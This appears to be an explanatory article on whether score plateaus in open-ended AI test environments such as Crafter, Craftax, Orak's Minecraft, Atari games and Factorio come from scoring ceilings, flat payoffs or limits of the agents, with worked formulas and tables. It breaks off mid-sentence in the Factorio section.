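# Whether Plateaus in Open-Ended Environments Come from the Environment or from the Agent

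## What a plateau is and what can cause it

In tests of artificial intelligence, a plateau is a stretch over which newer, larger or longer-trained systems score about the same. Plateaus are familiar from exams with a fixed set of questions, but they also appear in games and simulations with no obvious end, where one might expect better players to keep scoring higher. A plateau there has three main explanations. The scoring may no longer capture what the better players do. Better play may add little to the score, even when it is measured accurately. Or the systems may still lack a skill that the next part of the game requires.

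Which of these explanations is right matters for a wider dispute over how much extra intelligence helps in the world. If scores level off at the best result any player could reach, that is some evidence that extra intelligence helps little in similar settings. If they level off far below that result, or only because further progress isn't counted, the plateau doesn't provide that evidence.

### Agents, environments and scores

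An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and its environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game, a simulated economy, or a computer full of files. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes their interaction as a loop. The agent takes an action, the environment changes and returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state before it acts again. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its internal state into an action. Observations are often partial. For example, an agent in a maze sees only the corridor in front of it, and two doors in different places may look the same but require different moves.

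Many recent agents are language models, which can act only through a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and context. An agent's score therefore measures the model and harness together. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that require reproducing the results of published research code. At the same reasoning setting, the model GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in a harness named Codex CLI and 51.3% in one named CORE-Agent. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent, so CORE-Agent is not simply the worse harness. When an agent stops improving, the cause may be the model, the harness, or how well the two work together.

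"Open-ended" has a loose sense and a strict one. In the loose sense, an environment is open-ended if it has no single task whose completion ends it. Minecraft is a common example. Players gather materials and make tools that unlock other tools in a fixed order, called a tech tree, but a player who reaches the end of the tree can keep building.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the strict definition of open-endedness, which applies to a whole process rather than to an environment alone. The definition involves a system that produces a sequence of artifacts (designs, game levels, successive versions of an agent) and an observer who tries to predict them. The sequence is novel if, for an observer who stops learning at any point, every later artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. It is learnable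 if seeing more of the history always makes later artifacts easier to predict. An open-ended system has both properties. A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because nothing it shows is new once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts this definition and places many present systems on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents.

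A plateau is consistent with either sense of open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon, such as AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to both the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network, so the environment may have been a limit even with so many task variants. They also expect POET, a method that evolves terrains alongside the agents that must cross them, to stop progressing once the agents can solve every terrain it can represent.

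Three quantities are easily confused in discussions of plateaus. Capability is what the agent is able to do. The outcome is what it brings about in a given run, such as a working program, a profit or a city. The score is the number the evaluator gives that outcome. Agents with similar scores can still differ in their outcomes. In Nadgir and colleagues' results, the leading agents' accuracies were too close to distinguish statistically, but the agents differed in efficiency and reliability, which accuracy does not measure.

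### The environment ceiling and headroom

The value of a policy is the total reward that it collects on average. For a run of fixed length, with reward r at each step and E standing for the average over everything random, it is

V(policy) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T].

The environment ceiling, V*, is the best expected score that any policy could reach under the environment's rules. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) defines the optimal value in this way, as the supremum over policies: the smallest number that no policy exceeds. Headroom is the distance still to go:

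headroom = V* − V(agent's policy).

Reinforcement learning researchers usually call this shortfall regret. An agent with no headroom is playing as well as the rules permit, whatever its score.

V* is an expected value, so a lucky agent can beat it in a single run. A record progression, the series of successive best results, may also climb past V* if players make enough attempts and publish only the best one. Where a game generates a new map for each run, V* is an average over all maps, including those on which nobody could do well.

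V* also depends on how rewards are combined over time. If a run can go on forever, the sum of rewards may grow without limit, so the designer has to maximise something else. Murphy gives two options, the average reward per step and a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. The choice changes how much better play is worth. With a discount of 0.99 per step, an agent that takes 17 steps to collect a reward of 1 receives 0.84, while one that takes 15 steps receives 0.86, a difference of 0.02.

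What the agent can see is another such rule. V* ranges over policies that see only what the agent sees, so it may lie well below what an all-knowing player would achieve. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives a related limit for text tasks. Its "reliability ceiling" is I(X;Y)/H(Y), the share of the uncertainty about the right output Y that the input X can remove. No model of any size can exceed this ceiling, because processing an input cannot add information that the input lacks. Supplying more context can raise the ceiling, just as giving a player a map can raise V* without making the player more capable.

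A shortfall caused by limited memory or computing time counts as the agent's rather than the environment's, because V* is defined without limits on either. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* treats agent design as a search for the highest return under constraints on both, and an agent may be the best possible for its size even though a larger one would do better.

V* is much harder to find than to define. Murphy calls computing the optimal policy under partial observation "wildly intractable", even for someone who knows exactly how the environment works. Outside small or specially built environments, researchers have to estimate or bound V*.

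### Three environments with the same scores

In an invented example, a laboratory tests five generations of an agent in three environments. The average scores in each environment are 20, 60, 88, 90 and 90.

One of them is a list of achievements worth 90 points in all. The fourth generation completes the list. The fifth completes it in half the time and then builds a railway, but railways aren't on the list, so it also scores 90. This is a scoring ceiling, a limit set by how results are counted, above which better play doesn't raise the score. A cap on points or a time limit can have the same effect.

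Another example is a small farming economy in which the agent decides what to plant and the score is the season's total income. The laboratory has checked every possible plan, and the best one earns 91 on average. The payoff here is flat because better play changes the total income little, and even a perfect sixth generation would add only one point.

The last is an exploration game in which a human expert, playing under the same rules, averages 400. The fourth and fifth generations both make stone tools but never smelt iron. They have hit an agent limit, a plateau below the environment ceiling caused by what the agent cannot yet do. The expert's average shows that V* is at least 400. It may be far higher, because the expert may not play perfectly.

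| Environment | V* | Headroom at a score of 90 | Cause of the plateau | What much better play would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of achievements | 90 | 0 | Scoring ceiling | The outcome, but not the score |
| Farming economy | 91 | 1 | Flat payoff | Neither by much |
| Exploration game | At least 400 | At least 310 | Agent limit | Both |

A chart of the scores looks the same in all three cases. To see why, it helps to write the gain in score from one generation to the next as a product:

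gain in score = (score per unit of outcome) × (outcome per unit of capability) × (gain in capability).

Capability has no agreed unit, so this product is only a way to organize the possible causes of a flat curve. The product is close to zero when any one of its factors is. In the list of achievements, the outcome still improves, but the score no longer rises with it. In the economy, the score still tracks the outcome closely, but greater capability barely improves the outcome.

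The exploration game is a little different because its plateau depends on what the chart's horizontal axis measures. If the axis measured the relevant capability itself, an agent limit need not produce a flat line, because the points would cluster at one place on a rising curve. Real charts use release date, model size or training time instead, which spreads the points out into a plateau. The fifth generation may well be better at chemistry or translation, but it has not improved at whatever the game requires next.

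An intermediate case would arise if the fifth generation had learned half of what smelting iron requires, because the game awards nothing for half. Capability in the relevant sense would then have risen while the outcome stayed the same, as in the economy. The two cases differ in headroom. In the economy, all improvements up to perfect play add at most one point in total, while in the game at least 310 points lie beyond the step. Such a plateau is an agent limit, but a misleading one, because the agents may be closer to the next rise than their scores suggest.

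Usually, only part of an environment's curve is flat. In the farming economy, for example, the score rose 40 points from the first generation to the second. Whether one point in 91 is "little" also depends on what a point is worth. An extra 1% of income is a modest sum for a village but a large one for a large country.

### Saturation and stagnation in language-model benchmarks

The invented example treated two scores of 90 as the same. With real data, someone has to decide when results are close enough to count as level. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, offer a way to do this for benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. They collected 60 text-based benchmarks, mostly from evaluation reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and recorded the scores of the top five models on each.

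They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. Stagnation may come from a weakness the models share, noise in the evaluation, a test too coarse to register real differences, or flaws in the test itself. Later models or better evaluation may end it. In the invented example, the list and the economy are saturated, while the exploration game has only stagnated.

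To measure the effect, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the uncertainty in that gap. Let s₁ and s₅ be the two scores, as fractions between 0 and 1, and let n be the number of test items. The calculation runs as follows:

m = n^α, with α = 0.5 by default

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference, which estimates how much the gap would change by chance if the test drew different items. R is the gap divided by SE. The last line converts R into an index between 0 and 1 that approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to SE. The exponent α deliberately departs from the textbook formula, in which m equals n, because the benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand and the textbook formula would give the largest almost no measurable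 noise. Setting α to 0.5 replaces the number of items with its square root.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 (about 48%) had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues label high, and 14 of those reached 0.9 or more. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the past two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to have lower index values, partly because the formula includes the test-set size, n, and a larger n shrinks the error.

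The headline figure of "nearly half" also depends on α. When Akhtar and colleagues raised α from 0.5 to 1, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band of the index. The figure comes from one reasonable setting of α, so it is less robust than the finding that some benchmarks are much more compressed at the top than others.

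### Why the index cannot identify the cause

The index uses only the scores and the number of items, so it would give the three invented environments the same value if they had the same percentage scores on the same number of items. Any other statistic that uses only those numbers would also fail to distinguish them.

A calculation with the default settings shows that the index does not even register whether scores are high or low. Take a benchmark with 400 items, so that m is 20, and suppose that the top five models run from 90% down to 87%. The standard error of the difference is then

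√( [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13] / 20 ) ≈ 0.101.

The gap of 0.03 is about 0.30 standard errors, and exp(−0.30²) is roughly 0.92. If the top five instead ranged from 30% down to 27%, the same steps would give a higher index.

| Top five scores | Standard error of the gap | R | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% down to 87% | 0.101 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| 30% down to 27% | 0.143 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 13% down to 10% | 0.101 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

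Models that fail seven questions in ten score as more saturated on the index than models that fail one in ten, because a gap of three points is harder to tell from noise at 30% than at 90%. The chance variation in a score is measured by s(1 − s), which is largest at 50%. The last row follows from the symmetry of s(1 − s). Replacing every score with its distance from 100% leaves the index unchanged, so a leaderboard near the bottom of the scale gets the same value as its mirror image near the top.

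The index does not effectively test the second condition of the definition, closeness to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues have no independent estimate of the ceiling for 60 different benchmarks, and they use the best observed score in its place. This keeps the method reproducible from public data, but it also puts the top model at the ceiling of every benchmark by construction, so the condition is always met. The index therefore measures only the first condition, and the 29 benchmarks with high values are a mixture of saturated and stagnated ones.

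Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this, and two of their cases show it. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to keep its questions out of training data, has an index of 0.99 with top scores around 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues read as a sign of stagnation in the models. The best model on MATH-500 can gain less than one point because the scale ends at 100%. On LiveBench, up to 21 points may remain, or fewer if some questions have wrong or disputable answers, and the index can't be used to determine which. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a set of slides on the same study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles, to show that stagnation can end after a breakthrough in how models work. The earlier cluster of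 scores on that test was not the limit of the task.

This mistake is also easy to make with more theory. Majumdar adapts the index to look for evidence of his reliability ceilings, and takes a high value as a sign that performance has reached an empirical ceiling at the top score. Most of the writing benchmarks he examines have high values but top scores well below the maximum. He takes this to suggest that the right answer depends partly on taste, which no model could infer from the prompt. That may be true for writing, and his account fits the mathematics results, where the highly saturated benchmarks all have near-perfect top scores. But models that share training methods may also share weaknesses, and five models with the same weakness would produce the same cluster of middling scores. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence from outside the leaderboard, such as how often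 careful human judges agree about the same pieces of writing.

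## Ceilings built into the scoring: finished lists, time limits and counting errors

A scoring ceiling should be the easiest cause of a plateau to find, because the evaluator wrote the rules that create it. But agents often level off a little below the ceiling, and the average score alone doesn't show whether the scoring rules or the agents' own weaknesses are responsible. The research games Crafter and its successor, Craftax, show how to distinguish the two causes.

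### Crafter's list of 22 achievements

Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. The player gathers materials, builds tools, fights monsters, and has to eat, drink and sleep. Each playthrough, or episode, takes place on a new map and ends when the player dies or after 10,000 steps. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced the game with a list of 22 achievements, which range from collecting wood to collecting a diamond. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, and making the pickaxe requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron.

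An agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each achievement in an episode, and nothing for repeats such as collecting a second diamond. It also gains 0.1 for each health point it recovers and loses 0.1 for each one it loses, but these amounts are so small that the total can hardly exceed 22.

The simplest summary of an agent's performance would be the average number of achievements per episode. Hafner uses a kind of geometric mean instead:

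S = exp( (1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent completed achievement i. The logarithm gives more weight to gains on achievements that the agent rarely completes. For example, Hafner considers collecting a diamond in 1% of episodes rather than 0% a meaningful improvement, but not collecting wood in 95% rather than 90%. The diamond improvement adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the sum, and the wood improvement adds ln(96/91), or about 0.05. With a simple average, the wood improvement would count five times as much as the diamond improvement.

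The formula also affects how a curve looks near the end of the list. Suppose an agent always completes 20 achievements and never completes the other two. Its score S is about 65. If it learns to complete each of those two half the time, S rises to about 94, and learning to complete them every time adds only 6 points. The average number of achievements would rise evenly, from 20 to 21 to 22. Two researchers with the same data could therefore disagree about whether the agent has reached a plateau if one plots S and the other plots the average.

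Crafter's official rules also set a less obvious ceiling. Each agent gets 1 million steps of experience, and its success rates cover all episodes in those steps, including those it played before it had learned anything. So an agent that starts from scratch can't score 100, however well it plays by the end. Hafner limited the steps so that the benchmark would compare learning methods rather than computing power. The best agent at the time scored 10.0, and human experts scored 50.5.

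### The last two items in Craftax-Classic

A faster version of the game made that budget much less of a limit. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter that runs about 250 times faster. An agent was trained on it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that adjusts the policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. After 1 billion steps, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor, the agent averaged about 90% of the maximum reward. In Hafner's tests, PPO had averaged 4.2 points out of 22. The comparison is loose because Hafner's agents learned from images, while this one received a symbolic description of its surroundings. Even so, much of the original shortfall evidently came from a lack of experience.

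An agent that scores 90% of the maximum seems to have almost no achievements left to learn. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained a PPO agent for up to 100 billion steps and recorded its success rate on every achievement. After 10 billion steps, the agent completed each of 20 of the 22 achievements in more than 90% of episodes. The other two, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant, remained much harder.

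| Training steps | Collect diamond | Eat plant | Average achievements per episode | Score by Hafner's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.7% | 0.0% | 17.3 | 57 |
| 1 billion | 14.9% | 3.3% | 19.1 | 75 |
| 10 billion | 30.5% | 20.3% | 20.3 | 87 |
| 100 billion | 41.7% | 52.8% | 20.8 | 93 |

The last two columns are calculated from the 22 success rates. (Hafner's official score would also include the early episodes.) Between 1 billion and 100 billion steps, the average rose by less than two achievements, which would look close to flat on most charts. The agent improved on only two of the 22 achievements, but its success rate on one of them, eating a ripe plant, rose from one in 30 episodes to more than half of them.

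These numbers come from a single training run. All the percentages in the last row, at 100 billion steps, are multiples of 1/36, which suggests a sample of about 36 episodes. With a sample that small, the 41.7% diamond rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Naderi and colleagues also tested the agent from 10 billion steps on 10,000 new episodes, and it collected a diamond in 35.0% of them. The apparent rise from 35.0% to 41.7% is smaller than that standard error, so the diamond rate may have levelled off. The improvement in eating plants is too large to dismiss as sampling error.

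*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that every Craftax-Classic map contains at least one diamond, so missing diamonds wouldn't explain a diamond rate that levels off at around 40%. The environment could still be the cause if diamonds are out of reach on some maps. Better evidence that the environment doesn't set this limit comes from an agent that finds diamonds much more often.

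SCALAR is such an agent. A language model reads the game's manual and proposes a set of skills, each with the conditions it requires and the effects it should have. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy for each skill. Once the first attempts succeed, the language model uses them to correct its proposals. For example, its initial proposal required 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron before the player went for the diamond, but 9 wood, 5 stone and 1 iron were enough.

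The next table compares SCALAR with other agents from 2026 studies. One comes from *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026), in which a language model invented skills from the game's source code and an agent trained on them without seeing the list of achievements. PQN is another standard learning method, used here with a memory of earlier observations.

| Agent | Training steps | Collect diamond | Eat plant |
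|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-SHARP | 100 million | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| PPO, tested by Naderi and colleagues | 1 billion | 14.9% | 3.3% |
| PPO, tested alongside SCALAR | 1 billion | 35.4% | 23.9% |
| PQN with memory, tested alongside SCALAR | 1 billion | 46.9% | 55.3% |
| SCALAR | 1 billion | 88.2% | 91.7% |

PQN with memory was the best of the six conventional agents that Zabounidis and colleagues trained for comparison. It received the same observations as SCALAR and trained for the same number of steps, yet it found a diamond about half as often. The best attainable rate must be at least 88%, so the conventional agents had hit an agent limit just below the end of the list. "PPO after 1 billion steps" doesn't identify one level of ability either, since the two PPO rows differ by about 20 points on each item. The difference is presumably due to how the researchers set up the agent and its training.

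SCALAR's results show that each of the two hardest achievements can be reached in most episodes, but not that one agent can finish the whole list. SCALAR trains only the skills that lead to a chosen goal, whereas the conventional agents received rewards for all 22 achievements.

The two items are hard for different reasons. To eat a ripe plant, the agent has to plant a sapling and stay alive for about 600 steps while it grows. The game's manual doesn't explain how to survive that long, and SCALAR never succeeded when Zabounidis and colleagues switched off the analysis of successful attempts. The diamond requires a long sequence of tools, and the agent has to search the map for it while seeing only its immediate surroundings.

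The reward can also favour ending an episode early. Naderi and colleagues' agent ended 69% of its 10,000 test episodes by walking into lava, usually after collecting most of the available reward. The share was 64% among episodes in which it had not found a diamond. Losing a health point reduces the reward by 0.1 immediately, while recovering it adds 0.1 later, and the agent discounts later rewards. Staying alive therefore has a slightly negative value unless the agent expects to find a diamond or eat a plant, and lava ends the episode without any penalty.

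When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying, it stopped walking into lava, and its success on both items rose substantially. The penalty did not change the maps or the achievements, so the environment allowed higher rates than the first agent reached. The first agent's lower rates still reflected a limit of the agent, though the training reward had encouraged it. An agent that could find diamonds reliably would have had a reason to stay alive even without the penalty.

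When agents have completed most of a list, small differences in their totals can hide large differences in ability. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could try any action with agents whose training excluded impossible ones, such as crafting without materials. On Craftax-Classic, where the paper puts the maximum return at about 21, one of the unrestricted agents averaged 19.8 and the best restricted agent averaged 20.5. According to the paper, that 0.7-point gap corresponds to finding a diamond in about 20% of episodes versus about 60%.

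### The much longer list in full Craftax

PPO came close to finishing Craftax-Classic, so Matthews and colleagues also built a harder game called Craftax. It has nine floors, with new enemies, weapons, potions and spells, and ends in a fight against waves of every enemy in the game. The achievement list grows to 65, and the maximum reward is 226.

Matthews and colleagues first gave 1 point for each achievement, as Crafter does. Agents that went down to the first dungeon usually died quickly, so agents learned to stay on the surface. The researchers then divided the achievements into four levels of difficulty, worth 1, 3, 5 and 8 points. Under the original scoring, the agents' scores could have levelled off on the surface because going down earned too few extra points to justify the risk. A stronger agent would have faced less risk and might have gone down anyway, so this plateau would have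 depended on both the scoring and the agents.

Even with the new incentives, agents are still far from completing this list. The highest average return in the study of impossible actions was 48.8, about 22% of the maximum. In a paper that first appeared in February 2026, Bornemann and colleagues wrote that they knew of no trained algorithm that had got past the first four floors: the surface, a dungeon of orcs, a dark mine and a sewer.

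Even that description may overstate what earlier agents achieved. In March 2026, Zabounidis and colleagues claimed that SCALAR was the first to reach the third floor, the mine, and reported that it did so in 9.1% of episodes. CODE-SHARP reached the mine in 47% of attempts on one set of tasks, but Bornemann and colleagues had kept the agents' health above a minimum to prevent early deaths. The two papers' accounts of who reached which floor first are hard to reconcile, but neither reports an agent on any of the lowest five floors.

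One obstacle is that the way down to the mine opens only after the player has killed eight orcs. Among the conventional agents, the one that entered the dungeon most often did so in 96.5% of episodes but never reached the mine. More practice at reaching the dungeon could hardly have improved its score, because the next points required it to fight well.

One of the game's designers completed every achievement in a single run after about five hours of practice, which shows that a player can get well beyond the point where the agents stop. The designer knew the rules thoroughly and could pause before each action, so the run is weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary player would learn. It also doesn't prove that the environment ceiling is 226, because V* is an average over many maps and even an excellent player might die on some of them. With the same kind of scoring, a perfect agent could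 add one or two achievements to the average in Craftax-Classic, while most of the points in full Craftax are still unclaimed.

### A three-way tie in Minecraft

Step limits can make a list harder to interpret. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on 12 video games, including Minecraft. The Minecraft test had eight items to craft within 100 steps. At each step, the model wrote a short program that called ready-made commands for actions such as moving and digging, so it didn't have to control the character directly. An item counted if it ended up in the player's inventory.

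o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each scored 75.0 in every trial, which corresponds to six of the eight items. GPT-5 scored 73.0 and GPT-4o 71.0, while three human novices averaged 70.8. All eight open-source models scored zero.

The lack of variation suggests that each model missed the same two items every time. Those items would have raised the score to 100, so the list had not run out. They may have required more than 100 steps even with excellent play, in which case the step limit capped the score at 75. Alternatively, a better player might have made them in time, which would mean the models had reached an agent limit. Running the test again with a limit of 500 steps would help separate these explanations. If the models then made the missing items, the step limit would have been at least part of the problem. If they still failed, they would probably lack some skill that the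 items require.

The tie is also weak evidence that the models are equally capable. With eight items and no partial credit, each item is worth 12.5 points, so models with different skills can easily get the same score. The same models were far apart in the benchmark's Pokémon Red game, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 63.9 and o3-mini zero.

The harness could also explain the tie. All the models played Minecraft with the same harness, which let them look up information, plan, review their mistakes and save programs that worked. Park and colleagues chose it because it worked best with GPT-4o. When GPT-4o chose its actions without this support, it made none of the items. With reflection and planning but no library of saved programs, it scored 50, and with the full harness it scored 71. These changes affected its score much more than replacing it with any of the models that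 tied, so a shared weakness in the harness could have stopped all three at the same point.

All three models date from 2025, so the result is also no guide to what current models can do in Minecraft.

### What happens when the game itself runs out

An evaluator can lengthen a list that agents have finished, as long as the game contains more to do. Orak's Pokémon test, for example, counts 12 story events up to the defeat of the first of eight gym leaders the player has to beat. GPT-5 scored 88.9 on this test, and the human novices scored 86.1. When a model reaches 100, the evaluator can add the later gyms and then the final champion.

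The main story of a Pokémon game ends when the player defeats the champion. The player can keep catching and training Pokémon, but there are no more story events to count. Similarly, a Minecraft player with the best tools and armour can still build a city or an automatic farm, but a score based on the tech tree is already at its ceiling. To measure further progress, the evaluator would need to decide what makes one city better than another, which is much harder than checking an inventory.

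A simpler option is to count the steps agents take. Suppose two agents both finish the story of Pokémon, one in 10,000 steps and the other in 40,000. Both would get a completion score of 100%, but the first played four times as efficiently. Orak already uses similar measures in two of its other games. In the courtroom game *Ace Attorney*, the score depends on both the number of steps and the correctness of the answers. In *Her Story*, where the player searches through clips of police interviews to find out the truth, the measure is the number of different clips viewed before finishing.

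In one test from the study of impossible actions, step counts showed a difference between agents that average return did not. The test was a short dungeon task in which the agent had to open doors to reach its goal. Agents with a simple network had the same average return, 0.9, whether they were trained with or without impossible actions. But those trained without them needed about 118 steps per episode, while the others needed about 161.

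Agents with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, all had a return of 1.0 on the same task and needed between 52 and 54 steps, so step counts barely distinguished them either. They may have been close to the fewest steps the task allows. Step counts also have a limit, because even a perfect player needs some minimum number of steps, and in a long game nobody may know that minimum.

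Step counts are useful only for comparing runs that reach the same end point, because an agent that gives up early uses few steps. A step also has to mean the same thing for every agent. In Orak's version of Pokémon, a model can press individual buttons or call a tool that carries out a longer sequence of moves. A model that mostly uses such tools will need fewer steps even if it plays no better. Finally, speed is a different ability from getting further in the game. If newer agents finish faster, they have improved, but we still don't know what they could do in a longer game.

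### Time limits in Atari games

Time limits can hide differences even when a game has no list to finish. Counting the episodes that reach the limit is one way to check for this. In the 10,000 test episodes of Craftax-Classic, only five reached the limit of 10,000 steps, and the median episode lasted 632 steps. The limit therefore can't explain why that agent missed so many diamonds.

In some Atari games, by contrast, the time limit mattered a great deal. These games, written for a home console of the 1970s and 1980s, were the main test of reinforcement learning in the 2010s. Researchers usually stopped each game after a fixed time, some after 5 minutes and others after 30. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, measured how much the limit affected the results.

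They trained Rainbow, a leading method at the time, on each game and recorded its scores at 5 minutes, at 30 minutes and without a time limit. In practice, the unlimited games were capped at 100 hours, and a game also ended if the agent went five minutes without any reward. They converted each score to a scale on which random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%, and summarized the results for the 58 games that had a registered record.

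| Time limit | Median score | Mean score | Games above the human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |

Removing the 5-minute limit raised the mean by about 65% but the median by only 20%. A simple model explains why. Suppose an agent earns r points per minute and would survive for L minutes if nobody stopped the game. With a time limit of C minutes, its score is

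score = r × min(L, C).

An agent that dies after three minutes gets the same score with a 5-minute limit, a 30-minute limit or no limit. One that would survive for 20 minutes scores four times as much with the 30-minute limit as with the 5-minute limit, but removing the limit adds nothing more. An agent that never dies scores six times as much in 30 minutes as in 5, and without a limit its score keeps growing for as long as it plays. Toromanoff and colleagues name *Atlantis* and *Enduro* as easy games where this happens.

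Only a few games need to behave this way for the mean to rise sharply. In an invented example, an agent scores 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 10% on five games with a 5-minute limit. It always dies early in the first four, so a longer limit raises only its score in the fifth, where it never dies. That score rises to 60% with a 30-minute limit and might reach 200% with no limit. The mean goes from 4% to 14% to 42%, but the median stays at 3% because the middle score hasn't changed.

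The size of the mean also depends on another scoring rule. If a game could go on forever with the score still rising, Toromanoff and colleagues counted it as 200% of the human record, because an infinite score would have made the mean infinite. Across 58 games, each such case adds about 3.4 percentage points to the mean, and would have added 6.9 if they had used 400%. The increase in the mean is therefore good evidence that the time limit had been holding some scores down, but the figure of 24.54% partly reflects the choice of 200%. Toromanoff and colleagues considered the median more informative.

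Time limits can also make successive agents look equally good. Three leading methods, Ape-X, Rainbow and IQN, had almost identical reported scores on *Atlantis* and *Video Pinball*. Toromanoff and colleagues explain that all three agents survived until the 30-minute limit and earned about as many points as the time allowed. The small differences between their scores were due to chance. As agents improved, more games would produce such ties, even if the agents still differed in how long they could survive.

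A known maximum can help reveal mistakes. The highest published score on *Atlantis* at the time was 2,311,815, supposedly from a 30-minute game. Toromanoff and colleagues concluded that it was almost certainly wrong because nobody could earn that many points in 30 minutes.

However, the time limit did not explain most of the agents' weakness. The human records came from sessions lasting several hours, so a 30-minute limit would have made the comparison unfair, but even without the limit, Rainbow scored less than 3% of the record in the median game. In most games, the agent lost long before a good human player would have. These results describe the agents of 2019, and later agents may be limited in different games or for different reasons.

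### The counter that overflowed at one million

Some scoring ceilings are accidental. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limits, they found several faults in the software that runs the Atari games. A game of *BattleZone*, for example, could get stuck, neither ending nor giving any more points, even after 20 hours of random actions. They also mention score counters that rolled over, producing a sudden negative score.

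The best-known case is the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its score counter had six digits, so it returned to zero at one million points. The software calculated the agent's reward from the change in this counter. If the agent earned 300 points when the counter stood at 999,900, the counter would show 200, and the software would calculate a reward of −999,700 instead of 300.

An agent that learns from its rewards would treat crossing one million points as a large loss. It could learn to stop collecting points just short of that score, even if it was able to play on for hours. Its scores would level off just under one million, as though it had reached the limit of its ability.

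No other strategy could have produced a higher total. The sum of the rewards is

(c₁ − c₀) + (c₂ − c₁) + … + (c_T − c_{T−1}) = c_T − c₀,

where c is the reading on the counter after each step. Everything cancels except the first and last readings, and the last reading is always below one million. The error therefore imposed a maximum on the recorded score, while the game itself allowed the player to go on earning points. In an ordinary time-limited game, the extra skill would merely have gone unrecorded. Here, using it at the wrong moment would have made the recorded score much worse.

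For years this hardly mattered because agents earned far too few points. *Montezuma's Revenge* was hard for them because a player must make long sequences of correct moves before receiving any reward. Go-Explore, a method that Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2019, made the error relevant. It records the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one, and explores from there instead of starting over. Toromanoff and colleagues note that it achieved the best results on the game at the time by removing randomness during training, which makes returning to an earlier situation much easier. They trained their own agents with randomness because they considered this closer to realistic tasks.

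Researchers can easily correct this error by adding one million points each time the counter returns to zero, but to find it they have to look at individual games as well as average scores. A drop of almost a million points in a single step, while the character is still alive and collecting treasure, is a clear sign that the counter has failed.

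## Environments whose score has no stated maximum

An environment can score something that can keep growing, such as the goods a factory makes or the cash a company holds, so that evaluators don't have to add new items whenever agents reach the end of a list. Such a score still has an environment ceiling, because an agent can produce only a limited amount in a run of limited length. This ceiling is harder to see than the end of a list, and agents can level off far below it.

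### How Factorio rewards larger factories

In the commercial video game Factorio, the player lands on a planet with ore, coal and water and builds machines that mine, smelt and assemble goods. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) turns the game into a test for language models. The model writes short Python programs that place machines, move items or look up what is on the map. It receives only what the programs print, including error messages.

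In the "open-play" task, each agent starts on a newly generated map, is told to build the largest factory possible, and has 5,000 steps to do so. A separate setting, "lab-play", has 24 fixed tasks, such as making 16 plastic bars per minute. Hopkins and colleagues later increased the number of tasks to 33.

The main measure in open play is the production score:

production score = Σ Vᵢ × (Pᵢ − Cᵢ)

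Here Pᵢ is the amount of item i that the agent has produced so far, Cᵢ is the amount it has used up, and Vᵢ is the item's price. Raw materials have fixed prices, such as 3.1 for iron ore and 3.6 for copper ore. The price of a manufactured item comes from its cheapest recipe:

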